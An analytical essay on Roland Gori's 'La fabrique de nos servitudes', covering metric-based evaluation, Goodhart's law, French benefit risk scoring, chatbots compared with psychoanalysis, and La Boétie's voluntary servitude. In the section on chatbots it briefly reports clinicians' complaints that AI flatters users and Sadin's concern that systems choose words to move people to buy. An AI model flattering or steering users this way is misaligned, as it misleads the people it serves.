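# Roland Gori's "La fabrique de nos servitudes" (2022) and its critique of algorithmic and technocratic power

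## Who is Roland Gori, and what had he argued before this book?

*La fabrique de nos servitudes* ("The Making of Our Servitudes") is an essay by the French psychoanalyst Roland Gori about how contemporary societies turn people into instruments, and how people come to take part in it. Gori calls this condition "servitude." Les Liens qui Libèrent published the book in 2022 and a 304-page paperback on 12 April 2023. The publisher describes the paperback, Gori (2023), *La fabrique de nos servitudes*, as a book about information as a means of watching people and giving them orders. Sébastien Navarro, who reviewed the book in À contretemps' *Roland Gori et la passion créole* in December 2023, found psychoanalysis, sociology, literature, history and quantum physics in it.

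By 2022 Gori had campaigned for about fifteen years against the scoring of professional work. In October 2022 he told Pratiques, a French medical journal, that a video of him telling a joke about a shepherd and an expert had drawn four and a half million views. The book extends his campaign from the workplace to digital life. Both draw on his older interest in what happens when a person speaks.

### From linguistic measures to the act of speech

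Gori began on the scientific side of psychology. He told Pratiques that he had a passion for neuroanatomy and that his professor pointed him towards a research grant in Paris. He took a diploma in clinical psychology instead, gave recruitment tests for a while, which he found pointless, and then worked at a psychotherapy centre in Châteauroux, in central France. There he assessed whether new patients were neurotic, perverse or psychopathic. His assessments interested the staff but did nothing for the patients, who kept coming back to see him.

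He still trusted measurement enough to base his doctoral thesis on it. He finished the thesis in 1969 under Didier Anzieu, a leading French psychoanalyst. In it, he analysed the language of alcoholic patients, in free group talk and in tests, to examine whether linguistic criteria were valid in clinical psychology. Anzieu said that Gori had caught every sound but had not listened to the patients at all. The remark shook Gori, who was already in analysis himself.

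His second and larger thesis, on the act of speech, was published in 1978 as *Le Corps et le signe dans l'acte de parole* ("Body and Sign in the Act of Speech"). In it, he argues that speech (*parole*), a person's own act of speaking, depends on both a linguistic code and a body with its drives. A transcript preserves the code but loses most of what the body contributes. He gives the example of phobic patients, who build walls of sound with their talk, which a count of their nouns and verbs would not reveal. Much of his later writing on scores follows the same reasoning, that a record can be complete and still leave out what it was made to capture.

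The state thesis qualified him for a professorship. He taught at Montpellier, where he set up a research centre in psychopathology, and ended his career as professor of clinical psychopathology at Aix-Marseille. He also practised as a psychoanalyst, and the education union federation FERC-CGT described him to its members as belonging to the psychoanalytic association Espace analytique.

From the 1990s he and his colleague Marie-José Del Volgo studied the conditions under which a statement in psychopathology is valid. They took the idea of a *scientific ideology* from the philosopher of science Georges Canguilhem. Such an ideology arises when a science goes beyond what it can prove because the public wants it to explain daily life. Gori applied the idea to fellow psychoanalysts who explained the revolt of May 1968 as a rebellion against the father, and to neuroscientists who reduced depression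 to a fault in the thalamus and hypothalamus.

Around 2003 to 2005, Gori concluded that psychoanalysis was losing its place in French universities, and he wanted to know why. In *L'avenir de la psychanalyse*, an interview with Branchereau (2014) in Montreal, he said that either a major scientific finding justified the change or something else had happened. He thought it was the latter. In May 2009 he told Le Snesup, the monthly of a French union of university teachers, that he owed his activism less to Freud than to Canguilhem and the historian Michel Foucault, who had helped him see why a theory gets a warm or hostile reception at a given moment.

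Gori pursued this in the books that followed. *La Santé totalitaire* (2005) and *Exilés de l'intime* (2008), both written with Del Volgo, argue that medicine and psychiatry regulate people's conduct as well as treat them. *La folie évaluation* (2011), written with Alain Abelhauser, Marie-Jean Sauret and others, attacks the scoring of professional work. *La fabrique des imposteurs* (2013) describes the kind of person who thrives under such scoring. A second 2013 book asks whether people must give up freedom to be happy. In a review in *Notes de lecture*, Le Cornec Ubertini found in it the argument that technical norms, adopted for security, crowd out political debate, and noted that Gori sees this as something people choose, not something technology determines.

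### How scores displace judgment

Evaluation by indicators means judging work by numerical scores instead of by reasoned discussion among people who know the work. Gori accepts evaluation itself, and told Branchereau that giving an account of one's work is a democratic duty and that democracy needs comparison. He objects to what happens when scores replace this discussion, and his argument has three steps.

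First, Gori argued that scores replace discussion, and his main example is the university. In Le Snesup (2017), he described a managerial university that requires scientific "production" and accepts publication in journals with high impact factors, which he compared to brands, as proof of it. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year. In *Evaluation et nouveau management public, entretien avec Roland Gori* (2023), published by the school inspectors' union SNCI-FO, he said that committees used to argue over whether an article was any good, but now need not read it because they look at figures such as the number of citations.

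Other academics made the same complaint. The Journal du MAUSS manifesto *Pour un cercle des professeurs disparus* stated that hiring and promotion committees no longer needed to read colleagues' work, since its value was already fixed "objectively". However, an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, described the national agency for evaluating research, AERES, as working through committees of experts and training them in, among other things, the role of peer judgment. Both accounts may be right, since AERES assessed institutions and the manifesto was about individual careers. But Gori's sentence about articles that no one reads is too sweeping as a description of French research evaluation, and he gives no figures for how often this happens.

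Second, professionals adapt to the score. French hospitals receive much of their money according to the procedures they carry out. In Pratiques (2012), Gori imagined a manager telling a children's surgery team that it had done only fifty of the hundred operations needed to balance its budget. He asked whether the surgeons were supposed to run children over at the school gates. People usually adapt in less extreme ways, as when pupils train for the test or journalists chase audience figures. Some go further and learn to produce the appearance that earns a good score. Gori calls them "impostors". He told SNCI-FO about a researcher who climbed the publication rankings by filling in his own survey questionnaires and who admitted, when caught, that he had grown too fond of the system.

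Third, work that is hard to count loses standing. Gori expects the humanities to suffer most, along with any form of care that depends on a patient's history. He also gave an example from physics, a Nobel laureate who told *The Guardian* in December 2013 that a university might not hire him today because he was not productive enough.

### Two questions, and a filter

Gori calls the reasoning behind all this *practical-formal rationality*, a term he adapts from the sociologist Max Weber. It is the reasoning of business and law, and in Le Snesup he reduced it to asking how much something brings in and whether it follows the formal procedures. Both questions are sensible, but answering them doesn't establish whether a treatment helped the patient or whether an article is true. Gori contrasts this with what Weber called substantive rationality, which is reasoning from ethical, religious or other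 values.

The distinction explains why he is unimpressed by the objectivity of scores. He told Le Snesup that reliability, which means that different judges agree, often stands in for validity, which means that what they agree on matters. Two assessors who count an article's citations will agree every time, even when the article is wrong, while two who read it may disagree. Where agreement is the priority, evaluators will therefore prefer the count, even if they are all honest and intelligent.

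Foucault used *savoir* ("knowledge") for the rules that decide which statements count as serious in a given period, and distinguished it from science. Gori argues that modern societies rarely censor unwelcome knowledge by banning it, and instead prevent it. His example in Pratiques is psychoanalysis. No one forbids it at the university, but evaluators treat research that has not appeared in English-language journals as worthless, and departments do not recruit people whose research is judged worthless. As its teachers retire, the subject disappears without anyone having decided against it. Ten years earlier, in Pratiques, he had said that people may say almost anything, provided it passes through the required channel.

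The mechanism is plausible and would work the same way on any field that publishes mainly in French or mainly in books. But it would remove such fields whether they were good or bad, so it does not show that psychoanalysis deserved to survive. Gori separately claims that no major scientific event explains the decline, but he mostly asserts this without supporting it, and he has an obvious stake in the answer. To his credit, he says that the earlier enthusiasm for psychoanalysis was as suspect as the present contempt, and he told Le Snesup that not everything was idyllic before the new forms of evaluation and that not everything in them should be thrown out.

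### Goodhart's law and the hospital

For the second step, adaptation, Gori relies on Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, according to which a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. His example for SNCI-FO is hand gel. Surveys found that hospital wards with the best infection control used a lot of it. Once the quantity of gel became an indicator, some wards ordered large amounts and scored very well but left the gel in storerooms, and infections did not fall.

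An invented ward makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose it discharges 100 patients a month and 5 of them come back ill, so 95 have recovered. Staff send people home when they are well, and the number of discharges is a decent guide to the number of recoveries. Now the hospital starts to score the ward on discharges. Staff send patients home a day or two sooner, and discharges rise to 120, but 30 patients come back. The score has gone up by a fifth and recoveries have dropped to 90. (The 30 will also count again when they leave a second time.)

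The same ward could also reach 120 by clearing the paperwork that keeps healthy people in bed. Then perhaps 6 of the 120 return and 114 have recovered. The score is the same either way, so Goodhart's law is a reason to distrust the number after it becomes a target, but it doesn't show that things got worse, which has to be checked directly.

In the early 2000s, the government put heavy pressure on English hospital managers to meet waiting-time targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, compared official figures with audits and patient surveys. It cited an audit which found that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Emergency departments had a target of four hours from arrival to departure. Official returns for 2004–05 showed 96 per cent of patients leaving within that time, but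 in an independent survey only 77 per cent said they had. Some of that gap may reflect patients misremembering how long they waited, so the altered waiting lists are stronger evidence of gaming.

Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the four-hour target again in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2023). Patients' departures bunch up just before the four-hour mark, which on its face is what Gori would predict. The economists used departure times away from the bunching to estimate how long those patients would have stayed without the target. The target cut their time in the department by 19 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, since doctors admitted more people to hospital wards. Mortality among the affected patients fell by 14 per cent. The economists attribute this improvement to the shorter waits and not to the extra admissions, though they call the evidence for this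 suggestive.

That result is awkward for the strong form of Gori's critique. He told Pratiques that quantitative performance indicators were "methodologically aberrant", but this one apparently saved lives, even though it bent clinical judgment. The result is easier to square with the milder position he took with SNCI-FO, that the point was not to smash the numbers, which exist to make people talk and not to shut them up. On that view, the 96 per cent figure should have started an argument with the patients, who put it at 77. Gori needs a way to tell in advance which targets will turn out like the hand gel and which like the four-hour rule, but he does not supply one.

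### The Appel des appels

While giving talks about these books, Gori met paediatricians, speech therapists, teachers and even computer scientists who all said they could no longer get the conditions they needed to do their jobs. Psychiatrists were already protesting against official talk of dangerous schizophrenics, and a campaign called Pas de zéro de conduite was fighting a plan to screen three-year-olds for future delinquency. At the end of 2008, he and another psychoanalyst, Stefan Chedri, launched the Appel des appels ("Call of Calls") to unite such protests. The philosopher Barbara Cassin and the sociologist Christian Laval were among the early participants.

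It grew quickly. Gori told Branchereau that more than 1,200 people came to the first national meeting, at a Paris arts centre on 31 January 2009, that as many came to Montreuil in March, and that over 1,000 gathered in Marseille. By April 2013 the manifesto had more than 90,000 signatures. The timing helped, because French academics were in revolt in spring 2009 against a reform of their careers. In *Les conditions de l'évaluation universitaire*, Cousin and Lamont (2009) described professional evaluation as central to that dispute, which had set academics almost unanimously against the government for three and a half months.

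Signatories of the Appel des appels accepted a charter of humanist values and organised themselves as they liked. The movement was not a party and had no local sections. Some signatories stopped, while others started small and kept going. The founding text opposed reforms that, in the name of an economic order, turned the professions into instruments of political power. The movement later worked with trade unionists too, for instance at a day of discussion in Paris announced in Pratiques' *L'Amour du métier*.

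Its most concrete demand, which came out of several study days on evaluation, was to abolish the evaluation agencies and replace them with councils of professionals and citizens. Gori told Branchereau that he did not want professions to go back to judging themselves behind closed doors. Professionals would sit on the councils with the people they treat, teach or judge, and with public and private funders. He did not say who would prevail if the funders and the surgeons disagreed about the missing fifty operations.

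## How does digital information produce servitude, according to Gori?

In *La fabrique de nos servitudes*, Gori argues that digital information governs people outside work much as hospital scores govern them at work. He explained much of his reasoning in the October 2022 interview, and some of it goes back to an article he wrote ten years earlier.

### From the prison to the motorway

Gori starts from Foucault's account of disciplinary societies, which shaped people by enclosing them in schools, barracks, factories and prisons. He told Pratiques that words like "norm" and "abnormal" were fairly rare before the second half of the nineteenth century. They spread with the second industrial revolution, along with institutions for making people normal.

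Gori thinks power no longer needs to enclose people. New technologies track them in real time and in much finer detail, so they are prisoners everywhere even though they can move freely. Gori calls this a *control society*, a term from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, and borrows Deleuze's image of the motorway. Drivers aren't locked in, but they can leave only at the exits, and cameras and toll gates can record where they go.

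Deleuze's 1990 essay on control societies describes a city that his co-author Félix Guattari had imagined. Residents open the barriers in their streets with an electronic card, but the card does not work on some days or at some hours. The barrier matters less than the computer that tracks everyone's position. The pandemic created something like this city. Hubert Guillaud, who edited the technology site InternetActu, told Berthier (2021), in *Une politique numérique de gauche est-elle possible ?*, that digital technology was becoming a toll for access to the city, with QR codes at the gate. But France suspended its vaccine pass in March 2022, so such controls can also be withdrawn.

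### Information as a way of giving orders

Gori told Pratiques that information today is "a way of giving orders". It prescribes how people should behave, or at least what they should believe, or pretend to believe, in order to behave as someone wants. This closely resembles a lecture Deleuze gave to film students in 1987, including the remark about pretending. The publisher of Gori's book adds in its description that pieces of information, the "molecules" of social life, have become the real targets of political and economic power. On this view, those in power are less interested in people than in the data they leave behind.

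Gori gives little detail about how a fact turns into an order, but a step counter can illustrate it. If the counter shows "4,000 of 10,000" instead of "4,000 steps", it adds a target that somebody chose to the measurement, and the wearer now feels behind. If an insurer then charges less to customers who reach 10,000, the same display works as an instruction with a penalty, even though the measurement hasn't changed.

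Gori's claim is too broad if he means all information, since a weather forecast does not order anyone to carry an umbrella. It does fit information that comes with a norm and with someone who can enforce it, and nearly all his examples are of that kind. He describes doctors, teachers and journalists living under a "soft law" of professional norms, which never forbids them to think but keeps them busy reaching their scores.

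Gori (2012) uses the factory as his model in *Comment retrouver la dignité de penser dans une société d'automatismes ?*. He quotes the philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote in 1934 that the method of industrial work had moved out of the worker's mind and into the machine. He thinks professionals' decisions have likewise moved from their heads to an evaluation program. The machines are now virtual, made up of databases, protocols and statistics, and can capture much smaller acts than an assembly line could. This helps explain why the publisher describes a net of norms that keeps getting denser. Each recorded act is one more thing to compare, and an average can easily become a standard.

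Gori also borrows the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard's idea that knowledge is now ranked by how well it translates into machine language. People now ask whether a statement works instead of whether it is true or just.

### The neuro-economic citizen

People are less likely to resist a norm if they take it for a fact of nature. Gori explains how this happens with Canguilhem's concept of *scientific ideology*, in which claims made in the name of a science go beyond what it can prove. According to the publisher's description, such ideologies legitimise an "economic naturalism", which turns the citizen into a "neuro-economic subject" and education into shaping skills for future competitions.

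Neuroeconomics is the study of how brains make choices, often using scanners. Researchers might find, for example, that a brain region becomes active when volunteers weigh a gain against a loss. A popular book might then claim that human beings *are* machines for weighing gains and losses, which the scans don't show. A ministry might conclude that schools should train children to manage themselves like small firms, and anyone who objects would seem to be denying a fact about the brain. Gori complained to Pratiques about the early part of this process, in which people treat signals on a brain scan as if they were the symptoms a clinician observes, and correlations as if they were causes.

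Gori calls the idea that science is a social construction absurd and dangerous. A culture can help or hinder a discovery, but it does not make the discovery true. His example is William Harvey's discovery of the circulation of the blood. Following the medical historian Henry Sigerist, Gori argues that baroque culture, with its taste for movement, made it possible to look at the body as a process, but blood circulated regardless of the culture.

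Gori is as interested in the vocabulary of competition as in the science. People learn to "manage" their emotions and even their grief as if these were capital. He traces the word "handicap" from an English game of chance ("hand in cap") to horse racing, where the best horses carried extra weight to even out the race. The word is now used for disabled people, and describes a person's chances of competing. The etymology is weak evidence, because people use "handicap" without thinking of horses, and Gori himself accepts that official recognition of disability protects those who have it.

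Gori draws on the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe to describe how mind and machine meet. In a passage from *Critique de la raison nègre* (2013), which Gori quotes in his book and À contretemps reproduces, Mbembe describes a new form of psychic life that relies on digital memory and on models from neuroscience and neuroeconomics. He writes that mental and technological automatisms now form a single bundle, and that this gives rise to the "fiction" of a new human subject, an entrepreneur of the self who must constantly adapt to the devices of the time.

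Mbembe's word "fiction" matters because he says only that a story about people is taking hold, not that they have become machines. Navarro, the reviewer, goes further and writes that so much time in front of screens leads our brains to imitate the machine and think in binary. This would need separate evidence, but Gori's argument doesn't depend on the claim, because a school can treat children as entrepreneurs of themselves however their brains work.

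### Information and speech

Gori's 2012 article opens with two meanings of the French verb *engager*. People engage themselves when they give their word, which creates a debt they must honour or lose standing among those who take people at their word. A cogwheel engages with a rack and moves where the mechanism takes it.

In Gori's 1978 thesis, the body set speech apart from a code. "La fabrique de nos servitudes" adds that speech also differs because someone answers for what they have said, while a message can be perfectly accurate without anyone being answerable for it.

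Information also displaces narrative. In his 1936 essay on the storyteller, the German critic Walter Benjamin observed that soldiers had come back from the First World War with less to tell. News, he argued, reached people already explained and had value only while it was new. Gori quotes Benjamin's comparison of a story to seeds that lay sealed in the pyramids for thousands of years and could still germinate. He also quotes Benjamin's view that advice is less an answer to a question than a suggestion about how a story might continue, so people must be able to tell the story before they can ask for advice.

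A hypothetical patient's file reads "back pain, six months, 7 out of 10". She tells her doctor that the pain started the week her brother took over the farm. The file is correct and lets the doctor compare her with other patients, while her story helps the doctor decide what to ask next. Gori wants medicine to keep both, and he writes that nothing prevents even the most technical medicine from making room for listening. He was gloomier ten years later, when he told Pratiques that narrative had shrunk to "storytelling", the English word that French speakers use for the marketing technique.

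Gori then uses Benjamin to defend psychoanalysis. Freud was surprised that his case histories read like novels, and Gori argues that psychoanalysis is in trouble mainly because it belongs to narrative knowledge, not because its method has failed. This argument is too convenient, because historians also tell stories and still have to show that they are true. A patient's account may be coherent but wrong about the cause of the pain, and the article offers no way to tell when that has happened.

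Gori asks only that, before people translate something into machine language, they discuss whether they need to, what the effects will be and where the limits lie. This resembles Hannah Arendt's view that people exercise judgment by considering other points of view, not by applying a rule, though Gori doesn't mention her in the 2012 article or the 2022 interview. When he discusses the failure to think in the article, he relies on Weil, who argued that fascism takes advantage of an absence of free thought more than it destroys free thought.

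### What Gori says about algorithms and AI

Gori says surprisingly little about how digital information produces servitude. In the Pratiques interview he talks about "the digital" and "new technologies" but never mentions algorithms or artificial intelligence. The book contains the phrases "algorithmic walls" and "digital rationality", which À contretemps quotes, but neither explains how any particular system works. Navarro writes that digital rationality and the abstract rule of the commodity stifle and corrupt our dealings with each other.

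Gori comes closer in the 2012 article, where he writes that a computer calculates prodigiously but does not know the meaning of what it does. He also warns that people who once submitted to princes and priests now submit to "intelligent machines" and to those who vouch for the machines' supposed objectivity. In context, though, these machines are mostly management databases and scoring programs.

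Most of what Gori describes, such as hospitals counting operations and committees ranking researchers, could be done on paper. In his account, digital technology adds speed, fine detail and reach. He doesn't think the technology determines how it is used. When a young woman at a screening of a film about him said that digital technology isolates us, he answered that we let ourselves be isolated by it, because dominant groups put it to perverse use.

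### Ranking families

Gori's argument can be tested against a real system used by France's family benefits agency, the CNAF. Since about 2010, the agency has given households that receive benefits a risk score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is that the household has been overpaid. Inspectors concentrate on households with high scores. In November 2023, the digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net published the code of two older versions. These used data on income, work, family, housing and how often people logged in to the agency's website. Low income, unemployment and receipt of the minimum income benefit all raised the score.

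Inspectors can visit people's homes and search their bank statements, and anyone who was overpaid has to repay the money, even after an honest mistake. In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. They argued that it broke data protection law and discriminated against vulnerable people.

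The idea of a control society fits this case well, because the agency doesn't confine anyone and the scoring continues for as long as the benefits do. The idea of information as command fits badly for the families, who could not obey scores they never saw. The order went to the inspector, who learned which family to visit. Weil's account of the factory describes the inspector's position better than the family's. The system needs only past inspections and a formula, not a theory of a neuro-economic citizen.

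Gori's contrast between information and speech fits this case best. A mother whose hours change every month will have a complicated file, which is more likely to contain errors. The score may predict that correctly, but it doesn't distinguish a mother whose employer keeps changing her shifts from one who is hiding income, and she can explain only after the machine has ranked her. Guillaud told Berthier that people dealing with such systems want a dialogue above all. He mentioned the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused some 26,000 families of benefit fraud, and sociologist Vincent Dubois's work on how French public services increasingly share data to check on claimants. This sharing means that a mistake in one office can lead to a refusal in another.

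Guillaud also asked why the state doesn't build systems to find people who aren't claiming benefits they are entitled to. The charity Secours catholique estimates that, on average, 30 per cent of those eligible don't claim. A score that identified them would use much the same data and take no more account of their stories, yet most of them would probably be glad to get a letter telling them what they could claim. This is a problem for Gori because it suggests that the purpose of a score matters at least as much as the fact that people are being scored.

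### When the machine answers

No one can reply to a risk score. But since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after Gori's interview, people have been having conversations with machines, often about their troubles.

*Artificial intelligence and psychoanalysis* (Rabeyron, 2025) offers the most careful comparison for a psychoanalyst's purposes. Rabeyron, a psychologist at Lyon 2 University, examines which ingredients of an analysis an AI could supply and finds that it could supply many of them. Patients can associate freely in front of a machine, which can offer its own associations and interpret dreams. It is also available during a panic attack at three in the morning.

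Other parts of an analysis are harder for chatbots to reproduce. They reply as soon as they have an answer, which leaves out the silences that matter. An analyst works partly from the feelings a patient stirs up in him, and Rabeyron doubts that a machine without a body or emotions could do the same. Even a perfect memory might be a drawback, because forgetting is also a way for an analyst to select. Gori's old professor made a similar point about catching every sound.

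Gori's contrast between information and speech is hard to apply to narrative. Rabeyron thinks an AI may be able to help patients tell the story of their experience, though within limits, since it handles symbols and probabilities without grasping meaning. But Benjamin defined advice as a suggestion about how a story might continue, and a language model does nearly the same thing when it suggests how a text might continue. If information means the score and speech means the story, chatbots have moved from information into speech.

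The promise is a better place to draw the line. A chatbot can produce the sentence "I'll be here for you next week", but it takes on no obligation by doing so, and the company may have changed the model by then. Aaron Balick, a psychotherapist who co-chaired a summit on depth psychology and AI in October 2026, gave his notes on it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Psyche* (Balick, 2026). The subtitle is about why a chatbot can say exactly what a therapist would and still not be doing the same thing. Gori could agree entirely, because he never took a transcript for the whole of speech, so identical transcripts from a chatbot and a therapist would not trouble him.

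They might not trouble patients either. Rabeyron cites a meta-analysis which found that chatbot therapy works for depression and anxiety, and an online survey in which 55 per cent of respondents said they would prefer an AI therapist, even though they had more confidence in a human one. When Rabeyron wrote, detailed trials comparing chatbots with human therapists were still lacking. If such trials show equal results, Gori will have to explain what patients lose with a chatbot. Rabeyron argues that patients who believe they are meeting someone else are really looking at themselves, and may end up lonelier.

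Several clinicians have also complained that AI flatters its users. In *IA, IA, dis-moi qui est la plus belle ?* (2026), a lecture for the Paris Psychoanalytic Society, Martin Joubert compared AI to a mirror that is always listening and always positive. The psychologist Zoé Dewinter said in Daily Science's *Chatbots et santé mentale* (2026) that a person whom you constantly agree with does not move forward. Gori described almost the reverse, a world in which professionals suffer because they are constantly scored as falling short.

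The idea of command may still apply, in a softer form. The philosopher Éric Sadin told Libération (2025) that these systems analyze how we express ourselves to find the words that will move us, mainly so that we buy things. Advertisers have the motive, but Sadin's remark doesn't establish whether chatbots already work this way. In *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (Hayes, 2026), the sociologist Sherry Turkle made a point closer to Gori's, that people start to judge their human relationships by what the chatbot can deliver. If she's right, people adopt a norm from the chatbot without being ordered to, and a friend who is tired or disagrees falls short of it.

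Didier Eribon, the French sociologist and biographer of Foucault, attacks psychoanalysis. Zazoom's *Il filosofo Didier Eribon* (2026) summarises a la Repubblica interview from 4 December 2026 in which he called psychoanalysis dogmatic and reactionary, said ChatGPT was better, and compared analysts to robots, "totally programmed". According to Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Didier Eribon* (2026), he also considers psychoanalysis a homophobic pseudoscience and would rather spend his money on travelling. A reviewer in Il Giorno, whose opening lines appear in Zazoom's *Didier Eribon Liberarsi finalmente della psicanalisi* (2026), reduced his new book to a choice between Foucault and psychoanalysis, a choice Gori has declined to make for thirty years.

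Eribon's remark about ChatGPT is partly a joke about fees and is not evidence of whether chatbots help. His remark about robots is more serious. When an analyst explains a gay patient's desire by a doctrine fixed in advance, the patient is not, in Gori's sense, hearing anyone speak. He is receiving a norm from someone with authority over him, even though no computer is involved. Gori cannot consistently dismiss this objection, since he told Pratiques that society had used psychoanalysis to justify domination before abandoning it. His contrast can still hold, but only as a contrast between two ways of treating people, either of which a human being can adopt.

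## Why do people accept servitude?

Gori's title refers to "our" servitudes because he thinks people help create them. He takes the idea from Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French judge. La Boétie probably wrote his essay, *Discours de la servitude volontaire*, at 16 or 18, according to the French national library's (BnF) catalogue. The full French text appeared only in 1576, thirteen years after his death, when Protestants were using it to stir up rebellion.

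### A tyrant has only two eyes

In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (trans. Harry Kurz, 1942), La Boétie asks how a million people can serve one man who has two eyes and two hands like everyone else. He thinks fear might explain why two people, or possibly ten, submit to one man, but a million who do so must lack the desire to resist him. The tyrant relies on his subjects to spy on and beat one another, so nobody has to fight him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," La Boétie writes. He compares tyranny to a fire that goes out when it has no more wood.

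La Boétie's first explanation for why people keep obeying is habit. One generation submits to force, and the next, which has known nothing else, does willingly what its parents did because they had to. Entertainment also keeps people obedient. When the people of Sardis rebelled, the Persian king Cyrus didn't want to keep an army there, so he opened brothels, taverns and public games, and never had to use force against them again.

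But La Boétie thinks the main support of tyranny is a chain of people who profit from it. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand profit under the six hundred. Millions more are tied to the tyrant through this chain. He thinks the courtiers at the top are worse off than the peasants, who only have to do what they are told. A courtier also has to guess what the tyrant will want next and make himself want the same thing.

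La Boétie's claim that withdrawing support is enough holds for a whole people but not for one person. If a single courtier resigns, someone else takes his place. La Boétie partly recognizes this when he remarks that lovers of liberty, however many they are, achieve little under a tyrant because they don't know of one another. His advice is hard to follow until people can find out who else would refuse. The Appel des appels was partly an attempt to solve that problem. Gori told Pratiques that he wanted to help people who were trying to resist meet and see what they had in common.

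### Academics as petty tyrants

In a passage that À contretemps quotes from the book, Gori is surprised by how alike servitude and revolt have looked over the centuries, though he admits that a comparison is not an argument. He had used La Boétie more pointedly in 2017, when Le Snesup asked why so much criticism of the managerial university had achieved so little. His first reason, which he called terribly banal, was the voluntary servitude of academics. He said they dream of becoming the experts who decide what counts as valuable, and would prefer to choose whatever serves them. He also blamed institutional violence and the belief that there is no alternative. Asked about academics who hound "recalcitrant" colleagues, he said that technology and law, which once freed people, were becoming "logical straitjackets" with the help of La Boétie's *tyranneaux*, or petty tyrants.

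Part of the comparison with La Boétie works well. Evaluation by indicators depends on academics who sit on committees, supply the figures and rank one another, which no ministry could do alone. A lecturer who has spent ten years publishing in the right journals has a reason to defend the ranking that gives those articles their value. And a researcher who drops a subject because it won't score, before anyone has objected to it, resembles La Boétie's courtier.

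This account works less well at the top, because a university has no tyrant. The chain is closer to a circle, since a professor who scores colleagues in spring may be scored by a committee of them in autumn. Everyone can be worse off under this arrangement and still be unable to stop alone. Some academics presumably join committees out of ambition, as Gori suggests, but others may join because they fear who would take the seat if they didn't.

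Dejours (2023), in *La clinique du travail à l'épreuve de la servitude volontaire*, points out that work is absent from both La Boétie's description and his explanation of servitude. Dejours asks whether servitude also involves putting one's intelligence and work at someone else's service. The point is mostly fair, although La Boétie's courtiers do "kill themselves with work". This supports Gori's argument, because a scoring system cannot run on obedience alone. Someone on the ward has to use skill to work out how to reach the target with the staff available.

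### Passivity and the death drive

Ambition doesn't explain why people who gain nothing from servitude accept it. When an interviewer for Pratiques remarked that people suffer but do not revolt, Gori answered that human beings are somewhat complacent about submitting to arrangements that make them passive, and he gave two reasons for this.

One of Gori's explanations for servitude is Freud's *death drive*. Freud proposed in 1920 that living beings tend to reduce tension, and ultimately to return to a lifeless state. When this drive turns outward, it appears as aggression. Gori doesn't explain how it produces obedience, but presumably passivity is restful because someone who follows the protocol doesn't have to decide anything.

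Gori made a similar argument in his 2013 book on freedom and happiness. According to the review in *Notes de lecture*, he drew on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan and the social psychologists Stanley Milgram and Jean-Léon Beauvois to argue that people do not necessarily want freedom. In his view, freedom can frighten them, as the thought of death does, and an abundance of technical norms spares them from thinking.

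The other reason people accept servitude is that they need events to make sense. Dominant groups offer a story that puts events in order, and people would rather accept a painful, false one than face chaos. Suppose a nurse hears that her ward is struggling because it is inefficient. In this story she is to blame, but it also explains her exhaustion and gives her something to do about it. She can't easily give it up until she has another. Gori thinks his contemporaries have failed to imagine other stories, so they put up with what they deplore.

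Researchers could test this second reason by comparing staff who meet regularly to discuss what is going wrong with staff who have the same targets but no such meetings. If people keep a false story because they lack a better one, the first group should be less docile. Gori does not offer this comparison.

The death drive is much harder to check, because both obedience and violent rebellion count as signs of it. It also has almost the opposite role in the 2013 book. There, according to the review, social life turns people's aggression back on themselves as guilt or conscience, and guilt holds society together. The same drive would then explain both why people take responsibility for their actions and why they stop doing so. An analyst can try out an interpretation on one patient over several years and see how the patient responds, but no one can do this with a society.

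Milgram's experiments also suggest a simpler explanation, that people obey partly because they are isolated. Many of his volunteers obeyed an experimenter who told them to give another person what they believed were severe electric shocks. But when two other participants, secretly working for Milgram, refused to continue, most volunteers stopped as well. A drive towards passivity would hardly vanish because other people refused. Gori could reply that this drive is only one force among several, but then it explains rather little. La Boétie's account fits the result better, since he thought isolation kept people obedient.

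### Who could refuse?

Gori told Pratiques that others reduce us and that we let ourselves be reduced. In his reply to the young woman at the film screening, he likewise assigned responsibility to both dominant groups and everyone else, and none to the technology. He wants other kinds of knowledge to exist alongside digital technology and even economic reasoning, and doesn't want to destroy either one.

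Gori's "we" includes people in very different positions, though. A teenager whose classmates arrange everything in one group chat may find that it isolates her, but leaving by herself will isolate her more. The whole class could leave together and lose little. The company that runs the chat, rather than the teenager, chose how it works.

Gori ended the 2013 book with Bartleby, Herman Melville's clerk, who answers instructions with "I would prefer not to". Gori suggested that citizens give the same answer to orders incompatible with their status as citizens. Refusing is easier for some people than for others. Gori told Pratiques that he had reached the top grade of professor and no longer risked much personally, so he could stop producing articles for promotion and think about what was happening. A benefit claimant who refuses to fill in an online form may lose the benefit. In *Vivre parmi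 les machines intelligentes*, the philosopher Roger-Pol Droit writes that paying taxes or working in an office is now almost inconceivable without screens, apps and passwords.

La Boétie would not call all of this voluntary. He excuses a nation that war has forced to obey, and he says that people born under the yoke deserve pity and forgiveness because they have never seen liberty. By that standard, servitude was not voluntary for the families whom the French benefits agency ranked with scores they never saw. It is voluntary for people whose cooperation a system needs and who could bear the consequences of withholding it. That describes many of the doctors and professors Gori knows best, at least if they act together.

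### Consent, comfort and deceit

The philosopher Fourneret (2016), in *Existe-il une structure de servitude volontaire dans les technologies de l'information*, asked whether critics of digital technology can rightly use La Boétie's phrase "voluntary servitude". He found three elements in the *Discourse* (habit, entertainment and the way some people enslave others) and looked for each in digital life.

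Habit and entertainment are easy to find in the use of digital tools. Nobody forces people to use these tools, but they are so widespread that doing without them is nearly impossible. People who post selfies enjoy their friends' praise. Fourneret's best example of consent is the car-sharing service BlaBlaCar. A passenger travels more cheaply than by train and feels free because he chose the service. He also hands over a lot of information about how he lives, which Fourneret says the service sells to other companies. He never asks what led him to want the service.

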